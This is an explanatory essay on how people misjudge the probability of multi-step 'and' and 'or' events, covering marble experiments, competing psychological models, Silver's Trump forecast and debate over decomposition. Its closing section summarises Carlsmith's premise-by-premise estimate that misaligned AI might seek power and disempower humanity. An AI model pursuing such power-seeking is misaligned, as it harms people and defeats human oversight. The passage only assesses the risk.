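# Conjunctive and disjunctive event bias: why multi-step risk estimates mislead

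## "And" events, "or" events and Bar-Hillel's 1973 experiment

People tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. These tendencies, known as conjunctive and disjunctive event bias, matter when judging a plan with many steps or a machine with many parts. Maya Bar-Hillel, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, demonstrated both with bets in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973). Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, psychologists at the same university, made her result widely known in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974).

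### The arithmetic

A compound event consists of several single events, its components. A conjunctive event happens only when all of its components happen, while a disjunctive event needs at least one. Brockner, Paruchuri and colleagues (2001), in *Regulatory Focus and the Probability Estimates of Conjunctive and Disjunctive Events*, give an example of each. Finishing a doctorate is a conjunctive event because the student has to propose a dissertation, gather the data, analyse them, write the thesis and defend it before a committee. Finding a job is a disjunctive event for a business student, who can accept only one job and so needs only one good offer.

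Two components are independent if the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. For independent components, the probability of the conjunction is the product of the separate probabilities:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, illustrate the rule with two boxes of marbles, one 50% black and the other 80% black. Someone who draws one marble from each box gets two black ones with probability 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40. If a hundred people try it, about fifty draw black from the first box, and about 80% of those fifty, or forty people, also draw black from the second.

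Components often do affect one another, and then the rule needs conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that certain others have happened. For two components, as Abel, Schulz and Nelson (2025), in *Subjective probability is modulated by emotions*, write it, the probability of the conjunction is the probability of one component times the probability of the other given the first. With three components the chain grows by one link:

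P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

A building project might have three stages: design, construction and inspection. A delay in any stage makes the whole project late, and each stage on its own has a 90% chance of finishing on time. If the stages are independent, the project has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, chance of finishing on time. But if one firm does all the work, a punctual design suggests that the firm is competent. The chance of punctual construction, given a punctual design, might then be 95%, and the chance of a punctual inspection, given both, 98%. This raises the project's chance of finishing on time to 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 84%. A forecaster who ignored this dependence and multiplied three 90% chances would underestimate the chance of finishing on time by about 11 percentage points.

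For "at least one" the short way is to work out the chance of none and subtract it from 1:

P(at least one) = 1 − P(none)

The project is late if at least one stage is late. If the stages are independent, the chance that no stage is late is 72.9%, so the chance that the project is late is 27.1%. Adding the three 10% chances gives 30%, which is slightly too high because the sum counts a project twice if two of its stages run late.

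The example answers one question in two forms. "On time" is a conjunctive event, since every stage must keep to schedule, and "late" is a disjunctive event, since one delay is enough. The two are opposites, so their probabilities add up to 1. In general, the opposite of "A and B and C" is "not A, or not B, or not C", so anyone can rewrite an "and" question as an "or" question and back again. Rewriting the question doesn't change the project, but it does change the probability the reader sees for each stage, from a 90% chance of being on time to a 10% chance of being late.

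The gap between the probability of a compound event and the probabilities of its components depends on how many components there are and how they are connected. If each stage of a project independently has a 90% chance of finishing on time, the whole project has a 48% chance with seven stages and a 12% chance with twenty. Connections matter at least as much. The three-stage project would be late 10% of the time if its delays always happened together and 30% of the time if they never coincided. These are the lower and upper limits, and independent stages give 27%.

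### Betting on marbles

Paul Slovic studied how well people handle such products before Bar-Hillel did. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, describes the study, which Slovic published in 1969. One gamble paid out if a single event with probability p occurred. Another paid out only if four events all occurred, each with a probability equal to the fourth root of p. This makes the gambles equally good. If p is 0.5, for example, each of the four events has a probability of about 0.84, and 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 is roughly 0.5. People were nevertheless much more willing to play the gamble with four events.

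Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971), in *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice*, simulated situations where success requires a correct choice at each of several stages, such as choosing a mode of transport for each leg of a journey. Fischhoff lists their experiment, along with Slovic's and Bar-Hillel's, as finding substantial overestimation. In a reprint of the paper, Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1982) also cite experiments from 1958 which suggested that many people add the chances at successive stages instead of multiplying them. For two stages at 60% each, adding gives 120%, but the correct answer is 36%.

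Bar-Hillel asked her subjects to choose between two gambles, one on a single event and the other on a compound event. Tversky and Kahneman describe the events as draws from bags of red and white marbles. In the compound gambles, the marble goes back into the bag after each draw, so the draws are independent.

| Bet | Red marbles in the bag | To win, draw | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
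| Simple | 50% | red, in one draw | 0.50 |
| Conjunctive | 90% | red seven times in a row | 0.9^7 = 0.48 |
| Disjunctive | 10% | red at least once in seven draws | 1 − 0.9^7 = 0.52 |

A significant majority of subjects preferred the conjunctive bet to the simple one, and subjects also preferred the simple bet to the disjunctive one. In both cases, the preferred bet was less likely to win.

The gambles in each comparison had similar odds. Few people can tell without a calculator that 0.9^7 is just below one half, and choosing the worse gamble lowered a subject's chance of winning by only two percentage points. But if the subjects had been guessing, they should have split about evenly in each comparison, and in both the majority chose the worse gamble. A taste for complicated gambles can't explain the result either, because the subjects favored the seven-draw gamble in one comparison and rejected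 it in the other.

Bar-Hillel's own hypothesis was that the judged probability of a compound event leans towards the probability of its components. This single idea predicts both errors. In the conjunctive bet the component has a probability of 0.9, far above the true 0.48, so the judgment comes out too high. In the disjunctive bet the component has a probability of 0.1, far below the true 0.52, so the judgment comes out too low. (Tversky and Kahneman later attributed the lean to anchoring, the habit of starting from a number at hand and adjusting it too little.)

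Losing the disjunctive bet is itself an "and" event. The subject must draw seven white marbles in a row from a bag that is 90% white, and the probability of that is 0.9^7, the same as the probability of winning the conjunctive bet. Someone who wrongly believes that 0.9^7 is more than one half should therefore take the conjunctive bet and refuse the disjunctive one. This one mistaken belief would be enough to produce both of the majority's choices, though the choices alone cannot prove that the subjects reasoned this way.

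Bets don't require anyone to estimate a probability, but a choice reveals only which event a person would rather bet on. A subject who put the chance of seven reds in a row at 51% would make the same choice as one who put it at 90%, and a third might just like the look of a bag full of red marbles. Numerical estimates help with the last problem. Brockner and colleagues took their materials from Bar-Hillel's study and gave them to 81 Columbia University students as grids of X's and O's. A path through a grid picks one symbol from each row, and the students estimated what percentage of all possible paths consisted only of X's, or contained at least one X. Picking a symbol from a row is equivalent to drawing a marble from a bag, so a grid with seven rows, each 90% X's, reproduces the conjunctive bet. On average, the students' estimates were too high for all four conjunctive grids and too low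 for all four disjunctive ones.

People overestimate conjunctions less consistently when the conjunction is quite likely. Abel and colleagues showed people a jar of 90 blue and 10 yellow balls and asked about sequences of three draws. Participants overestimated the probability of sequences that included a yellow ball, but not of three blues in a row, whose true probability is 73%.

### Plans and reactors

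Tversky and Kahneman presented the choices in Bar-Hillel's experiment as one example of a general finding, drawn from studies of gambles and of probability judgments, that people overestimate the probability of conjunctive events and underestimate that of disjunctive ones. They then applied the finding to two kinds of judgment that people make outside the laboratory.

The first application was to planning. A new product can be developed only if every step in a series succeeds, so with enough steps, overall success is doubtful even when each step is very likely to succeed. If ten independent steps each have a 95% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is about 60%. Someone who judges the whole project by the 95% figure will be too hopeful about both the product and its launch date.

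The failure of a complex system, by contrast, is an "or" event. A nuclear reactor or a human body, to use their examples, malfunctions if any essential component fails. Suppose a machine has 500 essential parts, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a year. The chance that at least one part fails is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%, so a person who thinks mainly about how reliable each part is will underestimate the risk to the whole machine. Brockner and colleagues cite a similar concern from Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), that society underestimates how often complex technologies will fail because people do not grasp how many things can go wrong in them.

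Tversky and Kahneman extrapolated these applications from the structure of the events, without data on actual product launches or reactor failures. They likened a conjunction to a chain, whose probability people overestimate, and a disjunction to a funnel, whose probability people underestimate. The inference is reasonable, but it applies to real projects less directly than it may seem to. Bar-Hillel's subjects bet on bags of known composition, whereas a project manager has to estimate the chance of each step and may do so badly. If these estimates are much too low, the forecast for the whole plan can be too pessimistic, even if the manager combines them as optimistically as the subjects did.

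It is also not always obvious whether an event is conjunctive or disjunctive. Fischhoff, like Tversky and Kahneman, takes an example from nuclear power, but his is a conjunction: a valve malfunctions and nobody notices, an emergency arises in which the operators need that valve, and the backup valve is out of service for routine maintenance. We should expect people to overestimate the probability of an accident described this way. The two descriptions are compatible because a plant has many possible accident sequences. Each sequence is a conjunction, and an accident happens if at least one of them is completed. The bias would then push the estimate up within each sequence and down across the collection of sequences, and the general finding does not establish which effect is stronger.

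### The conjunction fallacy

A related but separate error, the conjunction fallacy, is to judge "A and B" more probable than A alone. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) gives the best-known example. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a concern for social justice, and the great majority rank "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A person can overestimate a conjunction without committing this fallacy. With the two boxes of marbles that Nilsson and colleagues describe, the true answer is 0.40, and someone who says 0.47 has overestimated it while still ranking it below both of its components. Fischhoff found this pattern in a study that, in most versions, asked people for the chance that three spinners would all stop on black. Fewer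 than half consistently rated the conjunction no higher than its least likely component, and those who did still tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities.

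## How people combine probabilities, and how large the error is

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for the errors people make with Bar-Hillel's bets. The explanations differ on what people do with the component probabilities, and so on how large the error should be.

### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman attributed both errors to anchoring. In their account, people start from the chance of a single draw and adjust it too little, so they overestimate the probability of "and" events and underestimate that of "or" events.

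Their evidence that people anchor came from other tasks. In one, a wheel of fortune produced a number between 0 and 100, and people then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. People whose number was 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and those whose number was 65 gave a median of 45. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. In another task, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Their median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, but 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there.

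Anchoring predicts the direction of the error but not its size, because it doesn't specify how far people adjust, or where they start when the components differ. If one box of marbles is 50% black and another is 80% black, someone who starts at 50% and adjusts downwards will never put the chance of drawing a black marble from both above 50%. But people often judge a conjunction to be more likely than its less likely component.

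### A weighted average

The configural weighted average is a more exact proposal. It assumes that people average the two probabilities, giving more weight to the smaller one:

estimate of P(A and B) = β × smaller probability + (1 − β) × larger probability

The weight β lies between 0.5 and 1, and a value of about 0.8 describes people's answers well. For the two boxes, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56, while the true probability is 0.40. For "or" events, the larger probability gets the 0.8 weight, so the estimate is too low.

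| Chances of the two components | Both happen: true | Both happen: weighted average | At least one happens: true | At least one happens: weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 40% | 56% | 90% | 74% |
| 20% and 90% | 18% | 34% | 92% | 76% |
| 90% and 90% | 81% | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| 10% and 10% | 1% | 10% | 19% | 10% |

The averages are wrong in every row, but they rank the four conjunctions correctly, which may be why people manage with such a rule. Nilsson and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that averaging is also easier than multiplying. A person takes a large part of the smaller number and adds a small part of the larger one.

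They tested the formula against multiplication in two experiments with students at the University of Basel. In the first, 29 students watched a computer draw 40 marbles from each of five boxes, then estimated the chance of drawing a certain kind of marble from one box and certain kinds from two boxes at once. The students then repeated the whole procedure. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a bonus.

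Practice helped the students rank the conjunctions better, and the correlation between estimated and true probabilities rose from 0.41 to 0.62. But their estimates remained too high, by an average of 0.18 in the first round and 0.17 in the second. Their estimates for single boxes were too high by only 0.03 or 0.04, so most of the error seems to have come from combining the probabilities.

To compare the two formulas, the researchers excluded students who answered repeated questions inconsistently. The weighted average, with β fixed at 0.8 in advance, predicted the answers better than multiplication did for 14 of 19 students in the first round and 13 of 21 in the second. Only the first-round majority was statistically significant.

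The second experiment tested whether people average because multiplying in their heads is too demanding. In each of three rounds, 41 students saw 100 marbles from each of four boxes, estimated the share of colored marbles in each box and judged 15 conjunctions. For 20 of the students, the computer displayed their own estimates on the boxes while they judged the conjunctions. The other 21 relied on memory. Students who relied on memory overestimated by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.08 for those with the display.

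The figure of 0.08 doesn't show how much the students with the display differed from one another. In the last round, 8 of the 20 committed the conjunction fallacy in fewer than 10% of their answers, and 6 did so in more than 90%. The display apparently helped some students to multiply and others to average more consistently. Over the whole experiment, the weighted average was the better fit for 18 of the 21 students without the display. With the display, it was the better fit for 10 of the 20, and one student's answers fitted both formulas equally well.

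Because only two formulas were compared, these results show that most students' answers looked more like an average than a product, but not that anyone computes an average. Averaging also fits poorly when the components are identical. The average of three 90% chances is 90%, but the people Abel and colleagues tested did not overestimate the true 73% chance of all three happening.

### Random noise

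A rival account holds that people use the right rule but make random mistakes. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, a paper whose final version appeared in 2014, supposed that people judge the chance of rain by recalling past days and counting the rainy ones. Each time they check a day, there is a small probability d that they misread it. The average estimate for an event with true probability P is then:

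(1 − 2d) × P + d

If d is 0.1, an event with a true probability of 10% gets an average estimate of 18%, and one with a true probability of 90% gets 82%. Noise therefore pushes estimates towards 50%, which raises those for unlikely conjunctions and lowers those for likely disjunctions. It can also produce the conjunction fallacy, because it sometimes puts two close estimates in the wrong order.

The researchers tested this with the law of probability theory that P(A) + P(B) equals P(A and B) + P(A or B). If noise is the only source of error, the errors on the two sides should cancel on average. They asked 83 people about 12 pairs of weather events in Ireland, such as "cloudy" and "cold". On a scale from 0 to 100, the two sides differed by an average of only 0.66, although people committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases. But a weighted average also passes this test. For the boxes in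 the table's first row, 56% + 74% equals 50% + 80%. Costello and Watts acknowledged in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (2016) that the rival model makes the same prediction.

Nilsson and colleagues found evidence against an earlier version of the noise account, which Costello published in 2009. If noise causes the fallacy, people whose answers vary most should commit it most. In the first marble experiment, the correlation between how inconsistent students were and how often they committed the fallacy was close to zero. In the second, the six students who committed the fallacy more than 90% of the time were the most consistent in the group with the display.

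Costello and Watts found the opposite pattern in data from 66 students. They measured the noise in each student's estimates with sums that should equal zero, such as P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A). Noise makes these sums positive. Students with higher sums more often committed the conjunction fallacy (a correlation of 0.57) and the disjunction fallacy (0.43), in which people judge "A or B" less probable than one of the two events alone. Costello and Watts presented this result as a response to a 2009 paper on the weighted average, not to the marble experiments.

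A weakness of their measure is that anyone who overestimates conjunctions, for whatever reason, will score high on the sum and also tend to commit the fallacy. Nilsson and colleagues measured noise more directly by comparing a student's answers to the same question on two occasions, but with fewer than 30 students they could have missed a modest correlation.

The simple noise account also implies that people commit the conjunction fallacy at most half the time, whereas more than 80% commit it in the Linda problem. Costello and Watts therefore added extra noise for compound events. Their simulated fallacy rates then differed by about four percentage points, on average, from those a 1996 experiment had found for 29 conjunctions. But the simulation used whichever true probability fit each conjunction best, and they described the result as a match, not a detailed prediction. In *Noisy probability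 judgment, the conjunction fallacy, and rationality*, Crupi and Tentori (2016) used newer experiments to dispute the original model's account of the fallacy.

The size of the overestimates is a bigger problem for the noise model. Noise pulls the average estimate towards 50% but never past it, so it can't turn a true 40% into 56%. It also can't explain why most of Bar-Hillel's subjects preferred a 48% chance to a 50% one, even though they knew what was in the bags and didn't need to recall past cases. Costello and Watts also fitted their model to a study in which people saw sets of colored shapes and estimated the chance that a random item was, say, a red square. When the true chance was 40%, the average estimates in two experiments were 50% and 51%, while the noise model gave 42%. Random error probably contributes to the fallacy, but people seem to overestimate conjunctions for some other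 reason too.

### Evidence on "or" events

Psychologists have studied disjunctions less, and the early results conflicted. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, counted two earlier studies that found many disjunction fallacies and three that found few. They asked 105 people, recruited from a law office's clients and from the University of Michigan, to rank A, B, "A and B" and "A or B" by probability. In one of the two problems, A was a rise in car prices and B was a better season for the Detroit Tigers than for the Cleveland Indians. In both, more than half of the participants ranked "A or B" below at least one of its components.

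In their second study, with 174 students at Ohio University, such errors occurred over 80% of the time. Some students read "A or B, or both" instead, which made no detectable difference, so the errors did not come from reading "or" as "one but not both". However, the ranking task may have inflated these rates because it did not allow ties. A student who thought "A or B" was as likely as A had to rank one above the other, and could commit the fallacy by choosing arbitrarily. Rankings also do not measure how large an underestimate is.

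Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *An account of subjective probability judgment for joint events*, asked for numbers instead. Eighty students and staff at an English university read five short descriptions of people, including Linda, and 40 judged "A or B or both". These 40 committed an average of 1.8 disjunction fallacies out of a possible 5. For Linda, they gave the likelier component 69% on average and the "or" event only 62%, which is at least seven points too low given their rating of the component. People did better when neither component seemed likely. In one such case, they gave the likelier component 47% and the "or" event 58%.

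In the second study, 60 students judged the same 12 pairs of weather events that Costello and Watts had used. On average, they committed the disjunction fallacy on 7.5 of the 12 pairs and the conjunction fallacy on 6.1. For 27 students, only the less likely event in a pair detectably influenced the "and" estimates, while both events did for just 5. Fisk and colleagues concluded that most people start from one event's probability and adjust it up or down by a nearly random amount. This is a form of anchoring, except that the adjustment can go in the wrong direction.

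This is weak evidence against the weighted average. Each student gave only 12 "and" estimates, and the larger component had a weight of only 0.2, so its influence would have been hard to detect. The researchers conceded that, with large enough random errors, both the weighted average and the noise account are broadly consistent with their results.

### How a list of possibilities raises the estimate

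People can also overestimate the probability of "or" events. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people judge the risk of an expedition by imagining difficulties it could not cope with. A vivid description of many such difficulties can make the expedition seem extremely dangerous, even if none of them is likely. If the dangers are hard to imagine, people may greatly underestimate the risk.

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people's estimates change when causes are left out of a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. They showed people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, including a branch for "all other problems", and asked what share of failures belonged to each branch. When the researchers removed some of the main causes, people should have moved their share to "all other problems", but they moved far too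 little. Car mechanics made the same mistake.

As a general explanation, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description brings more supporting evidence to mind. "The car won't start because of the battery, the fuel system or some other fault" can therefore seem more probable than "the car won't start". The effect is larger if people judge each cause separately and someone adds up their estimates. Costello and Watts note that the sum of people's estimates for several mutually exclusive events reliably exceeds their estimate that any one of those events will happen, and that the excess grows with the number of events.

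Noise alone would also produce that excess. If d is 0.05 and a failure has a true probability of 30%, people estimate 32% on average when they judge it as a whole. If they judge its six mutually exclusive causes separately, their average estimates add up to 57%.

People can thus underestimate an "or" event when they judge it as a whole and overestimate it when they add up its parts. Bar-Hillel's subjects knew about all seven draws, so listing the draws would have given them no new information. But an expedition's members may not have thought of frostbite or a broken radio, and listing these dangers may correct an estimate that was too low. Whether a longer list improves the estimate depends on how well people judge each item and whether they count overlapping dangers twice.

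### From the laboratory to forecasts

Most participants in these studies were students, and most of those in Basel had taken a statistics course. But Carlson and Yates found no difference between law-office clients and students, and Fisk and colleagues mention experienced physicians who judged combinations of symptoms more likely than single symptoms. Neither the clients nor the physicians were forecasting the outcome of a long plan.

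The experiments on the weighted average used conjunctions of only two components. For ten independent components at 90% each, any weighted average is 90% and the true probability is 35%, but the experiments don't establish that people would make an error of 55 points. The marble draws were also independent. Nilsson and colleagues saw no reason why dependence would change how people combine probabilities, and noted that the conjunction fallacy is about as common with dependent events as with independent ones.

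The students in Basel could learn each box's contents by watching draws, but a forecaster may have no comparable record for any step of a plan. The experiments also measured how people combine probabilities in their heads. A forecaster who writes down a probability for every step and multiplies them with a calculator won't average them, but the result can still be badly wrong if the probabilities are wrong or the forecaster ignores how the steps depend on one another.

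## Multiplying stages: Silver's Trump forecast and Carlsmith's AI estimate

Bar-Hillel's subjects overestimated the probability of a conjunction, but a forecaster who splits an event into stages and multiplies their probabilities can get an estimate that is far too low. The best-known example is Silver's forecast about Donald Trump.

### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver reasoned that Trump would have to survive six stages. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki article about the forecast, lists them as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

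Trump won the nomination, but that alone doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about the risks of AI, looked instead at what Silver's numbers implied partway through the race. By March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's estimates gave him a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) of passing the last two, while prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, put his chance at 74%.

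Yudkowsky granted that a low forecast in 2015 might not have been crazy. He objected to the method of listing stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability and multiplying until the outcome looks very unlikely. He named this the multiple-stage fallacy and thought three things usually go wrong with it.

One problem is that forecasters update too little when they assume the earlier stages have been passed. To judge whether Trump would collect enough delegates, Silver needed to imagine a race in which Trump had already withstood scrutiny and done well in the early states. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had instead pictured Trump as he seemed in August 2015. Knowing the rule for conditional probabilities doesn't fully solve this, because an imagined surprise changes people's minds less than a real one.

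Forecasters also overlook alternative routes, and so count a stage as necessary when it isn't. Yudkowsky didn't think this mattered much in Silver's case. But the wiki article adds that Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so the sixth stage never took place. Someone who assumed success at the fifth stage should have given the sixth a probability well above 50%.

Finally, people tend to choose middling probabilities, and multiplying enough of them drives the estimate for almost anything towards zero. Yudkowsky thought that people who had read about overconfidence were especially prone to this. To reach the markets' 74%, a forecaster would have had to give Trump something like a 90% chance of accumulating the delegates and then an 80% chance of winning the convention, and both numbers would have sounded rash without the markets.

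Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, exposed the problem another way, by adding up the candidates' chances. The race began with 17 candidates, who all faced similar hurdles. If each had a 2% chance, the total would be only 34%, although one of them was almost certain to win. A particular candidate could still have had a 2% chance if others had much more. But Trump was leading in the polls, so Silver needed a reason to put him below the average of 6%, and multiplying six 50% chances did not provide one.

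### A hidden common cause

A simple model shows how much the missing updates can matter. Suppose that Trump is either a strong candidate, with a 90% chance at every stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance at every stage. A forecaster who can't tell which, and thinks the two equally likely, will give each stage a 50% chance when considering it alone. But the chance that Trump passes all six is:

0.5 × 0.9^6 + 0.5 × 0.1^6 = 27%

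This is about 17 times Silver's product. Each success is evidence that Trump is strong, so the conditional probabilities rise quickly. The table also includes a much more doubtful forecaster, who starts by giving Trump a 4% chance of being strong.

| Chance of passing, given success so far | Six coin tosses | 50% chance that Trump is strong | 4% chance that Trump is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 50% | 50% | 13% |
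| Stage 2 | 50% | 82% | 32% |
| Stage 3 | 50% | 89% | 72% |
| Stage 4 | 50% | 90% | 87% |
| Stage 5 | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Stage 6 | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| **All six stages** | **1.6%** | **27%** | **2.1%** |
| **Last two, after passing four** | **25%** | **81%** | **81%** |

The doubtful forecaster starts at about the same total as Silver but gives Trump an 81% chance once he has passed four stages. So Silver's 2% could have been a sensible starting estimate even though his 50% for the late stages was not. He should have put more of the doubt in the early stages, before Trump had shown that he could win.

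Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* (2016) notes that success at one stage of a campaign can improve or diminish the odds at the next. An early victory might unite a candidate's opponents, in which case multiplying unconditional probabilities would overestimate the candidate's chances.

### Silver's own account

Silver published a long post-mortem in May 2016. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that Silver thought the biggest problem was the lack of a statistical model behind FiveThirtyEight's early forecasts. The site had expressed "subjective odds" as percentages, which made them look more precise than they were. Silver also thought there was too little history to support a model, since the modern nomination process dates only from 1972. In early January 2016 he was still giving Trump only a 12% or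 13% chance.

Silver suggested in the post-mortem that he should have started at 10% to 12%. Sam Wang, who ran a rival forecasting site at Princeton, distrusted this revision in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016). He thought the new figure was high enough to reduce Silver's embarrassment but low enough to preserve his credibility, and he doubted that Silver would have revised the number if Trump had lost.

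Silver told Pazzanese (2017), in *Statistician Nate Silver says conventional wisdom, not data, killed 2016 election forecasts*, that he and his colleagues had been "winging it". He did not blame anyone for doubting Trump in June 2015, but thought that he and others should have changed their minds faster by November, when Trump had survived many trials. This partly supports Yudkowsky's criticism that Silver didn't update enough on successes he had to imagine, since Silver admitted to updating too slowly even on successes he had seen.

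### Kaufman's defense

Yudkowsky's "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman on cryonics. Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman listed the many things that could go wrong and concluded that revival was unlikely. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) agreed that people can mislead themselves this way but denied that he had.

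His probabilities were already conditional. He had explained in a footnote that each one assumed nothing earlier on the list had gone wrong. For example, he thought it fairly unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a society that had got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers. He had also considered other routes, such as reviving the body itself, but put the chance of that below 0.1%. Nor was he looking for reasons to reject cryonics. He had set a threshold before building the model and would have signed up if the result had exceeded it.

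Kaufman conceded that his first version contained too many categories of "other" problems, which together had a 75% chance of causing failure, and he corrected this in a later version. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully absorb what they would mean.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pressed this last point. Kaufman's estimates implied about a 3% chance that a person would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that happened, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make most of the later failures less likely. Kaufman would have had to consider such explanations for each of about 30 probabilities. This criticism is harder to answer than Yudkowsky's because it applies even to someone who tries to condition every number.

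Kaufman thought the method was useful in general. Businesses use it to predict how many people will complete each step towards a purchase, and he said it works much better there than guessing the final rate directly. But a business can usually measure similar steps, while nobody has a record of people being revived. Another defender recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, which ran large forecasting tournaments, routinely multiplied stages. This shows that good forecasters can use the method, but doesn't establish that it improved their forecasts.

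The word "fallacy" has caused some confusion. The chain rule for conditional probabilities is a theorem, and one online commenter joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the rule is false. The commenter thinks forecasters go wrong by treating optional stages as required or by failing to condition properly on earlier stages. That seems right, but people may still be unable to estimate conditional probabilities well enough for the rule to help them.

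### Evidence on decomposition

Decomposition means splitting a question into parts, estimating each part and combining the estimates. *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, by Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, reports an early experiment in which about half of 151 people received a problem in its direct form and the rest received a decomposed version. Decomposition improved people's judgments, especially on problems they knew little about.

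Later work narrowed that finding. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) examined decomposition, in which people estimate a quantity by multiplying its components. For example, someone might estimate a city's yearly pizza consumption by multiplying its population by the number of pizzas each person eats. They first reanalyzed two published studies and found that decomposition improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain values, but not on six other problems. They then collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on 10 problems. Decomposition again improved accuracy for extreme and uncertain values, but it often reduced accuracy on other problems.

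These results concern quantities, not probabilities. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, the most relevant study, describes two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. Probabilities that the researchers calculated from the students' conditional judgments were more accurate than the students' direct judgments, and more consistent when the students answered again. The calculation seemed to help by reducing random errors and overly extreme probabilities. This is encouraging for decomposition, but the students were not forecasting, and critics of long chains worry that multiplication creates extreme probabilities.

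In the review *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to errors in the same direction. Suppose six stages each have a true conditional probability of 80%, so the chance of all six is 26%. A cautious forecaster who says 60% for each stage gets 5%. If some guesses were too high and others too low, the errors would partly cancel.

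None of these experiments tested Silver's method of multiplying a series of stages to forecast a yes-or-no event. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* reviews the research, reaches a similar conclusion, and suggests that about four dedicated forecasters could run a small experiment to test the method. So far, there is little direct evidence for either Yudkowsky's advice never to use it or Kaufman's confidence in it.

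### Carlsmith's six premises

The dispute matters for AI because one of the most detailed estimates of its dangers comes from multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that misaligned AI would seek power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, and an existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

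The report concerns AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones were true.

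| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
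| This leads to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In a 2025 online exchange, one critic misdescribed Carlsmith's report as giving only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. Two others pointed out that the premise is about strong incentives to build APS systems in particular, and the critic accepted the correction. One of the two would have given the premise 90% or 95%, because another kind of AI might prove more competitive. Another participant offered to bet against a figure as low as 90%, because people were clearly already trying to build such systems. Raising the premise to 100% would increase Carlsmith's product only from 5.1% to 6.4%.

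Carlsmith knew of Yudkowsky's argument and gave three warnings of his own. People may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises are true and to update their estimates for later ones accordingly. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the result. Finally, a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, which makes the product a lower bound. He would have added perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. But he also warned that using very few premises can hide how many things an argument requires.

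As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The two estimates are not independent, since he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises and tried to keep his probabilities consistent. He also called the numbers unstable. When he used low and high guesses for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

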